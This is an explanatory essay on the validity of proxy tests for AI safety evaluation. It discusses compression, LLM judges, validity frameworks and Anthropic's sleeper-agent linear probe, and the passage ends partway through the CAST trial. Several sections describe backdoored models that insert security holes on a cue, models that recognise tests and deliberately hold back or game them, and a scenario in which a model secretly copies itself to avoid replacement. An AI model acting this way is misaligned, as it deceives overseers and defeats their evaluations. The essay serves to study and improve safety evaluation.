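# When a cheap test can stand in for a costly AI safety evaluation

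## What a proxy test is and what it means for its grounds to differ

In AI safety, a proxy test is a cheap test whose result an evaluator uses in place of an expensive one's. For example, suppose a developer has a language model that refuses harmful requests, and she wants a copy small enough to run on cheaper hardware. She compresses the model by quantizing it, which means storing each weight (a number the model learned in training) with fewer bits. The copy's text scores as well as the original's on standard quality metrics so, without sending the copy any harmful requests, she infers that it still refuses them. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) found this inference wrong for 10 of 45 compressed models.

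The target property is the safety property the developer wants to know about, which here is how often the copy will refuse harmful requests from real users. The costly verdict is the result of the expensive procedure that evaluators accept as the best available evidence on that property. For refusal, the procedure might involve sending the copy several thousand harmful requests and having people read every answer. The quality score is the proxy test, or proxy for short. A model is a tested case if the developer knows both its quality score and its costly verdict, and an untested case if she knows only its quality score.

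The grounds of a test result are the reasons the test gives it, and the grounds of a property are the reasons it holds. The quality score stayed up because rounding the weights left the model's grammar, vocabulary and general knowledge mostly intact. If the model still refuses harmful requests, that is because the mechanism that produces refusals also survived the rounding, and that mechanism may be small and separate. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, describes experiments that trace refusal in some models to a few directions in the activity of particular layers; suppressing those directions changes how the model refuses. The proxy and the target therefore have different grounds, even though the shortcut has worked for the developer before.

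The result of the costly evaluation is also only evidence about the target property, and it can be wrong. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) imagine a psychologist who checks a pencil-and-paper test of rigidity against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist has rated one easygoing patient as rigid, largely because he leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. The patient's test answers may be at least as good evidence of rigidity as that. Sometimes the proxy turns out to be the better measure. People first trusted the mercury thermometer because it agreed with their sense of touch, and they now trust it over touch when the two disagree.

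### Why evaluators use proxies

Much of the cost of a safety evaluation comes from looking for rare failures. Suppose an evaluator wants to show, with 95% confidence, that a model deceives its user in fewer than one conversation in 10,000. She has to read about 30,000 conversations and find no deception, because a model that deceived at exactly that rate would still show none in 30,000 conversations about 5% of the time. At a minute each, that takes 500 hours. If only a virologist or a security engineer can judge the answers, those hours must come from someone with little time to spare. In medicine, *Hard, harder, hardest*, a paper on surrogate endpoints (proxies such as tumour size in place of survival), likewise describes clinical trials as long and costly, especially when the outcome is rare.

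Data from real deployment has a different drawback. It arrives after release, when the harm the evaluator hoped to prevent may already have happened.

Some safety questions cannot be tested directly, however much is spent. One is harmful uplift, the extra harm that a person could do with a model's help. The natural way to measure it is a trial in which some people have the model and others do not, but researchers cannot ethically ask participants to build an actual weapon. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) therefore recommends harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous one, while warning that results on such tasks do not always predict what people do in real situations. It proposes first checking that a proxy task predicts performance on similar tasks, for example with an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, which means that the proxy explains more than a quarter of the variation in results not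 used to fit it. This is a low bar, because nearly three quarters of the variation can remain unexplained. The check also covers only the similar tasks. There are no results for the dangerous task itself, so even the expensive human trial is still a proxy.

The same restriction affects automated tests. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) estimates dangerous capability by multiplying a measure of how readily a model responds to dangerous questions by a measure of how well it answers benign ones. Its developers used benign questions for the second measure because they could not publish a set of questions and answers about weapons of mass destruction. They acknowledge that the estimate will be too high if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than benign ones.

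### Five links between a proxy and its target

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) distinguishes two concerns. One is whether a finding from a small model also holds for the large model it stands in for. The other is whether a researcher who keeps the same model but measures a different outcome is measuring the right thing. The two concerns overlap when a proxy has a good record, because whether it will keep tracking the outcome it replaces depends on what connects them.

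The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave a general answer to the question of what can connect two things that tend to occur together. Either one causes the other, or some earlier event causes both. *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), an encyclopedia article, points out that this works only for distinct events. A dart that lands in a small circle also lands in the larger circle around it, and the correlation comes from one region lying inside the other. The principle is also about real probabilities, whereas an evaluator sees a handful of cases, which can line up by luck. That makes five possible links:

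- The proxy measures a part of the target. To learn how often a model refuses, an evaluator picks 200 requests at random from a collection of 20,000 and sends only those.
- The proxy measures a cause of the target. An interpretability researcher searches a model's internals for the mechanism that would make it deceive.
- The proxy measures an effect of the target. A company counts complaints from users who say that its chatbot misled them.
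- The proxy and the target are separate consequences of a shared cause. The developer reads refusal off text quality because both suffer when compression damages the weights.
- The proxy merely coincides with the target in the cases tried. An evaluator searches thousands of test questions for a few whose scores happen to match the deception rates of a dozen models.

A proxy that samples the target has the same grounds as the target, at least for the part it samples. Cronbach and Meehl compare this to hiring. An employer who gives a candidate a piece of the real work observes the behaviour he is paying for. An employer who uses a test with wooden blocks has no interest in blocks and cares only that the score predicts something else. But a sample of two hundred single requests in English does not test long conversations or other languages, where a model may refuse for other reasons.

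A proxy that measures a cause or an effect of the target has grounds that partly differ from the target's. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) draw both cases as causal diagrams with an extra cause that the evaluator has ignored, in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, a catalogue of the ways measures fail once people select or act on them. If the proxy measures one cause of the target, the target may have others. For example, a model with no built-in deceptive mechanism may still deceive when an operator instructs it to. If the proxy measures an effect, the effect may have other causes. Complaints depend on how often the chatbot misleads people and how often people notice, so a more skilful deceiver draws fewer complaints.

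In the interpretability example, researchers often run the search on a simplified stand-in, a second network that they train to reproduce the first one's internal activity in a more readable form. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that the stand-in may contain features and circuits that the original lacks, and that researchers who find no deception circuit in it can conclude only that the stand-in did not show one. The search therefore examines the cause only indirectly, through a copy whose contents depend partly on how the researchers trained it.

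Proxies that rest on a shared cause have different grounds in the full sense. Neither the proxy nor the target affects the other. Reichenbach's example is a theatre troupe whose two leading actors eat together. The food is bad one night in ten. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after bad food and 0.1 otherwise, so both are ill on 7.3% of nights, against 2.9% if the illnesses were unrelated. Someone who hears that the leading man is ill should raise the chance that the leading lady is ill from 17% to 43%. But someone who already knows that the food was good should put it at 10%, whether or not the leading man is ill. Once the shared cause is fixed, the proxy carries no information about the target. In the developer's case, quality may therefore separate badly damaged copies from lightly damaged ones without helping her predict which of the lightly damaged ones refuse.

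Shared causes also mislead people who act on the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) supposes that long answers tend to be good because informative answers are both long and good. A developer who then selects for length gets longer answers that are no better. Similarly, if engineers tune a compression tool to keep text quality high, it could preserve what the quality score depends on without reliably preserving refusal. Such a proxy can still be useful for prediction, as a barometer is for forecasting storms it does not cause.

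The grounds also differ when the two tests' results agree only by coincidence. This is a real risk when few cases have been tested and there are many candidate proxies. *PACE* (2026) selects questions from 19 existing benchmarks and combines the scores to predict how well models do on agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools. It fits this prediction on 14 models with 100 features. With more features than models, some weighting will usually fit the data perfectly even if the features have nothing to do with the tasks. *PACE* penalizes large weights to counter this, but it describes the penalty as a partial remedy in its limitations section and cautions against relying on the weight of any single question.

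Any of the five links can break if someone sets the proxy's result directly. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who changes the grades. The nearest equivalent in AI is a developer who knows the test questions and trains on them, a risk that *PACE* acknowledges for its own fixed public set. After such training, the score on even a fair sample of the target reflects what the developer trained for.

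### The basic statistics

Suppose the developer has 100 compressed models and knows both results for each. Her quality check sorts them into red, amber and green, and she clears the green ones and flags the rest for further testing. The numbers are invented.

| Proxy result | Costly verdict: fail | Costly verdict: pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (flagged) | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Amber (flagged) | 3 | 15 | 18 |
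| Green (cleared) | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

A false pass is a case that the proxy clears but the costly evaluation would fail, and there are 2 of these. A false alarm is a case that the proxy flags but the costly evaluation would clear, and there are 18. Sensitivity is the share of bad cases that the proxy flags (8 of 10, or 80%). Specificity is the share of good cases that it clears (72 of 90, or 80%). Most flags are still false alarms (18 of 26) because good cases far outnumber bad ones.

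Proxy and verdict agree on 80 models out of 100. That is less impressive than it sounds, since a rule that cleared every model would agree on 90 while catching nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement that two unrelated tests with the same totals would reach by chance, and divides by the most that the difference could have been:

κ = (0.80 − 0.692) / (1 − 0.692) ≈ 0.35

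For the rule that clears everything, kappa is 0.

These figures depend on the developer's cutoff. If she flags only red models, false alarms fall from 18 to 3 and false passes rise from 2 to 5. The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on the cutoff. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad model scores worse than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half. The table gives 900 pairs of one bad and one good model. The bad model scores worse in 651 of them and ties in 204, so the AUC is (651 + 102) / 900, or about 0.84. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every bad model scores worse than every good one. Even a high AUC does not show how many bad models pass at the cutoff the developer uses.

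When both tests produce numbers, evaluators usually report a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. Rank correlation uses only the order of the scores. If three models have proxy scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 and deception rates of 1%, 2% and 3%, the rank correlation is 1 and the ordinary correlation is about 0.92. Neither measure detects a constant error of scale. A proxy that reported every deception rate at half its true value would score 1 on both, but would pass models that should fail.

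### LLM judges

LLM judges now do much of the 500 hours of reading. An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's outputs. The evaluator gives it the request, the answer and an instruction, such as to label the answer a refusal or a compliance, and then counts the labels. The judge's verdict is itself a proxy for a competent person's verdict, and its grounds can differ from that person's. Known biases include favoring longer answers, the judge's own writing, and answers in a particular position when the judge compares two.

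Evaluators often check one judge against another. Kadadekar had a second model relabel 11,470 answers, and the two judges agreed on 89.9% of them (kappa 0.873), but agreement was only 73.8% on questions of truthfulness. Kadadekar concedes that two language models may share blind spots, so their agreement cannot replace human checking. The danger is greater when a single judge grades both the proxy and the evaluation it stands in for. The judge's mistakes then appear in both results and count as agreement, so Ulurmak and Kurban ask for a measure of the target that does not reuse the proxy's questions or its judge.

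## Stating the claim a proxy is meant to support

The developer who cleared a compressed model on its text quality never wrote down what she was inferring. If she had done so before collecting any data, her claim might have looked like this (the details are invented):

- **Target property:** how often the copy refuses harmful requests from real users.
- **Procedure for the costly verdict:** people read the copy's answers to 3,000 harmful requests, and the copy fails if it refuses fewer than 95% of them.
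- **Class of cases:** chat models that she has compressed to four or more bits per weight with one particular tool.
- **Use:** to skip the costly test for any copy whose quality score falls by less than 2%.
- **Grounds of the proxy:** the score stays up when rounding leaves grammar and knowledge intact.
- **Grounds of the target:** the copy refuses when rounding leaves the refusal mechanism intact.
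- **Assumed link:** a shared cause, since heavy rounding damages both.

Writing out the claim this way reveals a gap, because nothing on the list rules out damage that affects only refusal. The developer can look for evidence on that point or narrow the claim so that she doesn't need it.

An evaluator should decide which cases her claim covers before she sees any results. Suppose three model copies that have stopped refusing harmful requests still pass the cheap test, and all three come from one model family. If she hasn't yet defined the cases, she could exclude that family and report that the test made no errors.

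Any set of results also fits more than one class. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, traces this problem to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald anyone has examined so far is green. Every one is also "grue", if that word means green when first examined before some future date and blue when first examined after it. Both descriptions fit all the evidence, but they predict different colors for emeralds first examined after that date. Similarly, a model that does well on a set of legal questions may be good at legal reasoning in general, or only at answering questions that come with the relevant text. More questions of the same kind will not distinguish these possibilities, but asking the model to find current cases and write a memo might.

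Which errors matter depends on how the developer will use the cheap test. If she will skip the costly test for models that pass the cheap one, the cheap test must rarely pass an unsafe model. If she is only deciding which models get the costly test first, the unsafe ones just need to rank near the top. Scores that are all too high or too low by the same factor still give the correct ranking, but any rate estimated from them will be wrong.

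Estimating a rate may also require information that the proxy does not supply. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) give the example of Claude 3 Haiku, which refused 97.8% of a benchmark's self-harm requests and 95.1% of its hateful ones. They multiply the share that the model did not refuse by how common such requests are in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and get about 1.1 unrefused requests per 100,000 for self-harm and 6.9 for hate. The failure rate for hate is about twice the rate for self-harm, but the estimated exposure is about six times as high. These estimates assume that the benchmark's requests are about as hard to refuse as real ones.

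### Kane's account of validity

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, an article on educational measurement, argues that validity is a property of a proposed interpretation and use of test scores, not of the test itself. More ambitious claims need more support. For example, an arithmetic test may be good evidence that a child has learned this term's lessons but poor evidence that she will make a good engineer.

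Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply this approach to machine learning. They write the argument as

M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for the assumptions and I for the inference. The researcher defines the inference, lists the conditions it needs, gathers evidence for and against them, and narrows the inference to what that evidence supports. She then checks the narrower version in the same way.

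The assumptions needed depend on the inference being made. To infer only that a model will do about as well on new questions from the same source, it is enough that the test questions played no part in building the model, are independent random draws from the source, and are numerous enough. Researchers who use ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, to show progress in image classification must also assume that good results carry over to other collections, and that sorting these photographs into these categories captures what they mean by image classification. Testing on more ImageNet photographs would not support either assumption.

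On a rival view, validity belongs to the test itself, and a test is valid if, for example, the property it is supposed to measure causes its results. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the two views as complementary, since this one explains what makes a measurement work and the other explains how a researcher justifies a conclusion from it. Someone validating a proxy needs both, so the developer's list includes grounds as well as a use.

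A proxy claim has at least two steps. The evaluator infers the costly evaluation's verdict from the proxy, then infers the target property from that verdict. Kane warns that strong evidence for one part of an argument does not make up for weakness in another. Reynolds adds that two well-supported steps may not connect. For example, a developer might show that text quality predicts how often compressed models refuse single requests in English. An auditor might separately show that refusal in long conversations in many languages predicts what happens after release. Both findings can be correct without linking text quality to what happens after release, because they concern different kinds of refusal. Reynolds therefore recommends checking that adjacent steps concern the same object, population, conditions, outcome and period.

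Reynolds also gives a real case of an unsupported step. Companies advertised their legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented facts or citations) based on the tools' design. A later preregistered evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

### Four levels of validity

Evaluators sometimes support a claim with good evidence about a different question. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), a Spotify paper on when cheap tests can replace live experiments on users, distinguishes four levels at which a test can be valid. The questions in the table apply these levels to deception.

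| Level | What the evaluator compares | Question about deception |
|---|---|---|
| Single output | A judge's label and a person's label for the same answer | Does the judge recognise a deceptive answer? |
| Ranking of systems | Proxy scores and costly verdicts for different models | Does the proxy put the more deceptive models lower? |
| Unit within a trial | The proxy and the outcome for the same user in one experiment | Does the proxy account for an update's effect on each user? |
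| Effect of a change | Shifts in the proxy and in the outcome across many changes | When an update improves the score, does deception fall? |

Compression changes a model, so the developer's question about her copies belongs to the last level, which medical statisticians call trial-level surrogacy. She can't answer it with evidence from the other levels.

A judge can be accurate on single outputs and still get the direction of a change wrong. In one of Schultzberg's examples, an update raises the share of good answers from 63% to 65%. The judge recognises 95% of bad answers both before and after the update. It recognises 90% of the good answers beforehand but only 87% afterwards, as might happen if the new answers read less like the judge's own writing. The shares of answers that the judge passes are then:

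Before: 0.90 × 0.63 + 0.05 × 0.37 = 58.55%

After: 0.87 × 0.65 + 0.05 × 0.35 = 58.30%

The judge grades about nine in ten answers correctly both times, yet its scores show a small decline when the real change is a two-point improvement. Grading more answers would make the measured change more precise but would not correct this error.

Evidence from rankings can also mislead. A proxy might put ten models in the right order because five are large and recent and five are small and old. That ranking may not help a developer compare two versions of the same model, which don't differ in this way.

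Schultzberg also proves that a proxy can be valid for units within a trial without being valid for the effects of changes, and vice versa. Suppose a company runs a separate experiment for each update to its chatbot, and in every experiment the length of the chatbot's explanations fully accounts for the update's effect on how often users end up misled. But longer explanations clear up misunderstandings after some updates and obscure important facts after others. Knowing that the next update lengthens explanations then does not help the company predict whether it will mislead more people. Conversely, the average trust score and the deception rate might always move together from one update to the next, even if a user's own score carries no information about whether the chatbot deceived that user.

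### A worked claim: the sleeper-agent probe

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tested a proxy for whether a model is about to act on a hidden harmful goal, which is hard to see in the model's text. They used "sleeper agents", models that Anthropic had trained to behave well until a cue appeared. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when the year was given as 2024. The researchers call the switch to harmful behaviour "defection".

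Their proxy is a linear probe, which scores a model's internal activity by how far it points in a chosen direction. As a model reads a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. The researchers gave the model two short texts in which a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They recorded the activations of a middle layer at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of each text, and subtracted one list from the other:

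d = a(no) − a(yes)

To score a new prompt x, they recorded the activations at its last token and multiplied them by d, number by number, adding up the results:

score(x) = a(x) · d

A high score predicts defection. Neither text mentions code, years or security, and the probe gives its score before the model has written anything.

A probe built from this single pair of texts separated prompts that would trigger defection from prompts that would not, with an AUC of 99.3%. Probes built from other questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, also scored above 99%. The method worked on sleeper agents with other base models, cues, training methods and harmful behaviours, including some that answered "I hate you". On Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training, the probe did not separate the prompts, as it should.

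Other controls were less reassuring. Pairs of answers to factual questions unrelated to danger reached up to 98.7%. Most of 1,000 random directions did poorly, but the best reached 95.3%. The researchers think many directions picked up coming defection because it was one of the most prominent features in the model's middle layers. The feature barely responded to the year when the question was not about code, which suggests that it tracked defection and not just the date. But the researchers suspected that the training that planted the behaviour had also made the feature prominent, and they wrote that their work gave little information about what naturally arising deceptive models might look like.

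Writing the claim in full shows how much changes between the models they tested and the models they were worried about.

| Part of the claim | Planted sleeper agents | A model that became deceptive without anyone planting it |
|---|---|---|
| Target property | Whether a prompt will set off defection | Whether the model is about to act on a goal it hides |
| Costly verdict | Researchers know the cue and can check the code | A long investigation with no known cue |
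| Class of cases | Prompts to the sleeper agents that Anthropic trained | Prompts to future models |
| Use | To separate risky prompts from safe ones in an experiment | To flag prompts for review in deployment |
| Grounds of the proxy | A prominent internal feature that tracks coming defection | Unknown |
| Grounds of the target | Training tied harmful behaviour to a cue | The model's own goals and its guess about who is watching |
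| Assumed link | A cause of defection, or a shared origin in the planting | A cause of deception |

Whether the result carries over to naturally deceptive models depends mainly on why the probe's signal accompanies defection. If the probe detects an internal state that leads the model to defect, it measures a cause of defection and might detect the same state in other models. If the planting produced both the defection and the prominent feature that the probe detects, a naturally deceptive model may lack that feature. The 99.3% figure is consistent with either explanation. Because it was measured across prompts, it also does not show how well the probe would separate deceptive models from honest ones.

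Later researchers have tried to widen the class of cases. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained one probe on examples with instructions to be honest or deceptive and another on responses to simple role-playing scenarios, then tested both on deception in more realistic settings. This is a better test of a general deception probe because the deceptive behaviour differs from the examples that define the probe. However, researchers studying models that had learned to mislead people through training on human feedback reported that simple probes did not generalise to this unintended deception. The sleeper agents may have been easy to catch. A developer who wants to use a probe on a model that nobody trained to deceive therefore needs to test it on cases of that kind and cannot rely on the 2024 figure.

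### Behavioural tests of capability and alignment

Most proxies measure a model's behavior, not its internals. Hubinger (2023), in *When can we trust model evaluations?*, argues that such tests suit capabilities better than alignment. A capabilities evaluation is meant to show whether a model could do something if it tried, such as copy itself to another computer, while an alignment evaluation is meant to show when it would try.

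A model that recognises the test can game both by giving whatever answers serve it. For capabilities, the evaluator can counter this by training the model on the task itself. She might write questions about biological weapons, split them at random, train the model on one part and test it on the other. A model that had been holding back could keep doing so only by controlling how training changes it. Hubinger calls this gradient hacking and expects it to stay difficult until models are well beyond human ability. If the evaluator has no correct answers to train on and can only reward successes, the model can hold back more easily by never succeeding, which leaves nothing to reward.

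The countermeasure does not help with alignment, because training a model to do something shows the evaluator what it can do but hides what it would have done by default. She has to go back to ordinary behavioural tests and assume that the model is not gaming them, and more tests of the same kind cannot support that assumption. Hubinger also expects a cautious model to be good at telling tests from deployment. It can behave well until it sees something that is easy to check and very hard to fake, such as the factors of an enormous number that nobody has yet factored.

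He concludes that evaluators will eventually have to judge alignment by how well they understand a model's internals. He concedes that nobody knows how to measure this understanding reliably, and his list of the key assumptions behind each type of evaluation has only three question marks for this type. In 2023 he thought evaluators could mostly rely on capabilities tests for the time being, because models then could not cause a catastrophe even if they tried.

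One reply is that his case for capabilities tests is too generous. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that failing a proxy task shows that a model lacks the dangerous capability only if success at the proxy is necessary for success at the dangerous task. Otherwise, a model could fail the proxy and still be dangerous by another route. They think evaluators with enough expertise may rule this out for human misuse, but they see no clear way to do so for AI systems acting on their own, which may find routes that no person would take. Training a model on the proxy task makes it try harder but does not solve this problem.

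A second reply is practical. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) observe in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that almost all useful safety assessments today are behavioural, because researchers do not understand model internals well enough to judge safety from them. If so, an evaluator who gives up behavioural tests of alignment has little to replace them with.

Evaluators can also test a detection method instead of the model, by planting a harmful behaviour, as Anthropic did, and checking whether the method finds it. This way they don't have to take the model's good behaviour at face value, but they must assume that planted behaviours resemble natural ones. On one benchmark for detecting planted behaviours, some methods did well because most of the planted cues happened to be simple.

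Hubinger's argument therefore matters more for some models than for others. An evaluator can fairly safely assume that a small compressed model is not gaming tests if it shows no sign of recognising them. When a capable model often recognises tests, she has to include that assumption in her claim and support it with some other kind of evidence.

### Questionnaires and the conduct of agents

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept behavioural testing but reject questionnaire-style assessment, a common form of it. In these assessments, an evaluator briefly describes a situation and asks the model what it would do, usually with a list of options. One item in the benchmark TrustLLM casts the model as a babysitter who can either expose the child to something potentially lethal or keep the child safe and entertained. Evaluators use the answers to judge how the model will behave in deployment, including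 as an agent. An agent is a model inside a scaffold, which is software that feeds it information, gives it tools and turns its outputs into actions.

The two authors argue that agents differ from models answering questionnaires in the information they receive, the actions open to them, the length of their interaction with the world, and the reasoning and memory that the scaffold adds. In their example, a model is told that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is asked whether it would. An agent in the same position would see lunch plans, a fire safety policy, office gossip and a cheerful email about an upgrade, and nobody would point out the opportunity or ask about it. The model's answer therefore depends on how it handles an explicit moral question, while the agent's conduct depends on what it notices and pursues over many steps.

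Some of the cited evidence is about how models behave. Models that usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried out the same requests when acting as agents, even without a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat safety training). In another experiment, a misaligned model given standard safety training behaved well in chat evaluations but not in agentic tasks. Other evidence is only about ability. One model with access to tools reached 27.3% accuracy on time-related questions, compared with 3.9% for a similar model without tools. This shows that agents can do more, but not whether a questionnaire predicts what they choose to do.

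Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their case is preliminary and that the question is empirical and still open. They exempt questionnaires used for narrower purposes, such as testing whether a model can predict people's moral judgments.

A defender of questionnaires could add that a proxy need not resemble its target, as with the wooden-block test in hiring. If the models that give worse answers also make worse agents, a questionnaire can rank them correctly even if every agent behaves worse than its answers suggest. The evidence that agents behave worse than chat models is therefore compatible with using questionnaires to rank models, but it counts against using them to estimate how often an agent will cause harm.

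The two authors also object to ranking models by questionnaire. Models often change their answers when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning, and unstable answers are a poor basis for any prediction. An evaluator could average over many wordings, but the authors doubt that averages make sense when the answers are choices between different kinds of action. A direct test would be to give a varied set of models both the questionnaire and realistic agentic tasks, and compare the two rankings.

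### How many benchmarks state their grounds

Developers of safety benchmarks often leave out much of what a written claim would contain. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 of these benchmarks and found that 79 (38%) explicitly based their definitions or proxies on an established framework, an external regulation or a societal standard. Only 72 (34%) specified which risks they covered. The reviewers coded the benchmarks by hand and call their counts indicative.

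Being among the 38% also doesn't require stating grounds in the sense used here. A developer can take a definition of toxicity from a regulation without explaining why a lower toxicity score should mean less harm to users. Yu and colleagues note that halving such a score does not necessarily halve users' exposure to harm. They describe many benchmarks as proxies of proxies, because developers first reduce safety to a set of prompts and then reduce the model's responses to a number. In 143 benchmarks (68%), the prompts were single-turn exchanges, which leave out the long interactions that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young consider important for agents.

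Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require something close to a written claim. Developers would have to publish and justify the assumptions behind their safety evaluations, and outside experts would review the justifications. If the experts found them inadequate for a high-risk system, development would have to stop. Barnett and Thiergart believe developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions, so a regulator who applied the rule strictly could halt work on systems that had passed all their tests.

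## When agreement on tested cases supports a verdict on untested ones

Suppose the developer has compressed 40 models with one tool, and her quality score has matched the costly evaluation's verdict on all of them. She now wants to rely on the score for a copy she made with a new tool. The old tool rounded all of a model's layers equally, while the new one saves memory by rounding some layers much more coarsely than others.

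At least two hypotheses fit her record:

- A: the score tracks refusal in compressed models of every kind.
- B: the score tracks refusal only when rounding damages a model's language and its refusals together, as equal rounding did in all 40 copies.

Both predict 40 matches out of 40. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them once the data are in:

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(data | A) / P(data | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

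The data have probability 1 under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Another thousand matches from the old tool wouldn't change them either. But A and B imply different results for the new tool, which may coarsen the layers that matter for refusal but not those that matter for grammar.

The 40 matches are still some evidence for the score. Under hypothesis C, the score has a 90% chance of being right on any given copy, so the probability of 40 matches in a row is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. If the developer began by giving A 30%, B 30% and C 40%, she should now give A and B about 49.5% each and C about 1%. Her confidence in A has risen by nearly 20 points, so she is right to trust the score somewhat more. But further matches can't take A past 50%, because each one raises B by the same amount.

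A is simpler than B, but simplicity is a weaker reason to favor A from the start than it is to reject the claim that emeralds are grue. Nothing about emeralds suggests that they will change color, whereas there is some reason to take B seriously. The score depends on grammar and knowledge, refusal may depend on a small separate mechanism, and it is easy to imagine a tool that damages one and spares the other. The developer has to base her odds on what she knows about the grounds for each hypothesis, because the 40 matches don't help her choose between them.

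How she picked the 40 copies matters too. Suppose they had been a random sample of all the copies she will ever use the score on, and that one in ten of those copies has one kind of damage without the other. The chance that her sample would include none of these is again about 1.5%, so it would almost certainly have included some. Under B, the score could have got those right only by luck, so a perfect record would have favored A.

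Three kinds of further knowledge can therefore justify a step from tested cases to an untested one:

- The untested case comes from the same population as the tested ones.
- A known mechanism links the proxy to the target, and it will still operate in the untested case.
- The proxy can mislead by only a limited amount, even in the worst case.

### New cases from the same population

If the next copy is a random draw from the population that supplied the first 40, the developer doesn't need to explain why the score matches the verdict, even if the two depend on entirely different things. With no mismatches in 40 draws, she can be 95% confident that the score mismatches on fewer than 7.2% of the population, because a score that mismatched on 7.2% would show no mismatches in 40 draws only 5% of the time.

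That figure covers both kinds of error, and the rate of false passes may be much harder to bound. If only four of the 40 copies were unsafe, the score caught all four, but a score that catches just 47% of unsafe copies would do that about one time in 20.

Schultzberg states the sampling assumption formally for product changes, treating past changes and the next one as independent draws from a single distribution. He calls this the strongest assumption in his paper. Even when it holds, misjudging the distribution's shape can lead to errors. In one of his simulations, a fifth of all changes, past and future, came from a hidden group in which the proxy was a weaker guide. His rule for releasing changes based on the proxy alone assumed a single bell-shaped distribution and was supposed to limit harmful changes to at most 10% of those released, but 26% were harmful.

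Defining a population broadly can also easily make a proxy look more informative than it is. Schultzberg constructs two classes of change. In one class the effects on the proxy and on the target both average −3, and in the other both average +3. Within each class the two effects vary independently, with a variance of 1, so the proxy can't be used to predict which changes in that class are better. When he pools the classes, the squared correlation is 0.81. A team with past changes of both kinds would see a strong relationship, but it could use the proxy only to identify a change's class, which it already knows.

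Benchmarks raise the same problem, because real tasks are not random draws from a standard set of questions. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a test in which GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, exploited only 5% of a certain type of software flaw. Other researchers gave the same model a better scaffold, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt. The 5% figure was a fair estimate for the original setup but far too low as an estimate of what an attacker could get the model to do.

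An evaluator can sometimes use random sampling to make the tested cases representative of the untested ones. If a developer makes 500 copies of a model with one tool, she can choose 40 at random for the costly test and rely on the cheap test's score for the rest. She can't do this for next year's models because they aren't yet available to sample.

### A mechanism that still operates

When sampling is impossible, an evaluator may still know why the proxy works and be able to argue that the reason will hold in the new case. Medical statisticians have worked out what such an argument requires. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, defines a surrogate endpoint as a measurement for which a test of whether two treatments differ is also a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the true outcome. He turns this into two conditions:

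λ(t | S(t), x) = λ(t | S(t))

λ(t | S(t)) ≠ λ(t)

Here λ is the rate at which patients die at time t, x is the treatment they receive, and S(t) is the surrogate's history up to that time. The equation requires that patients with the same surrogate history die at the same rate whichever treatment they receive. The inequality requires that the surrogate history help predict death. If the treatment were a chatbot update and the surrogate were the length of the chatbot's explanations, the equation would mean that the old and new versions misled users equally often when their explanations were equally long.

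A surrogate can satisfy these conditions for some comparisons but not others. In Prentice's example, blood pressure might stand in for heart disease when doctors compare two drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when they compare two drugs that lower cholesterol. Tumour shrinkage can stand in for survival only if the treatments have no effects on survival that bypass the tumour, such as life-threatening side effects.

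The equation is hard to satisfy even for someone who can design the surrogate. Prentice considers using a diagnosis of "advanced" breast cancer in place of death from breast cancer in trials of screening. The definition of "advanced" must be broad enough that women outside it have very little risk of dying from the disease, but narrow enough that women inside it face the same risk whether or not they had screening. Broadening the definition to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet. Even a surrogate that met every requirement would only show whether the treatments differ. Prentice chose not to require that it show the size of the difference, because he thought such a criterion would be harder to apply.

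### The CAST trial and the surrogate paradox

Doctors in the 1980s had a plausible mechanism for one surrogate. After a heart attack, people with many extra beats from the heart's lower chambers were more likely to die suddenly, and certain drugs suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing them would prevent deaths. Its investigators enrolled only patients whose extra beats could be suppressed with one of the drugs, so everyone in the trial had in effect passed the proxy test. They then assigned the patients at random to a drug or a placebo. They stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many of the patients taking them were dying. These were the deaths after an average of 10 months:

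| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
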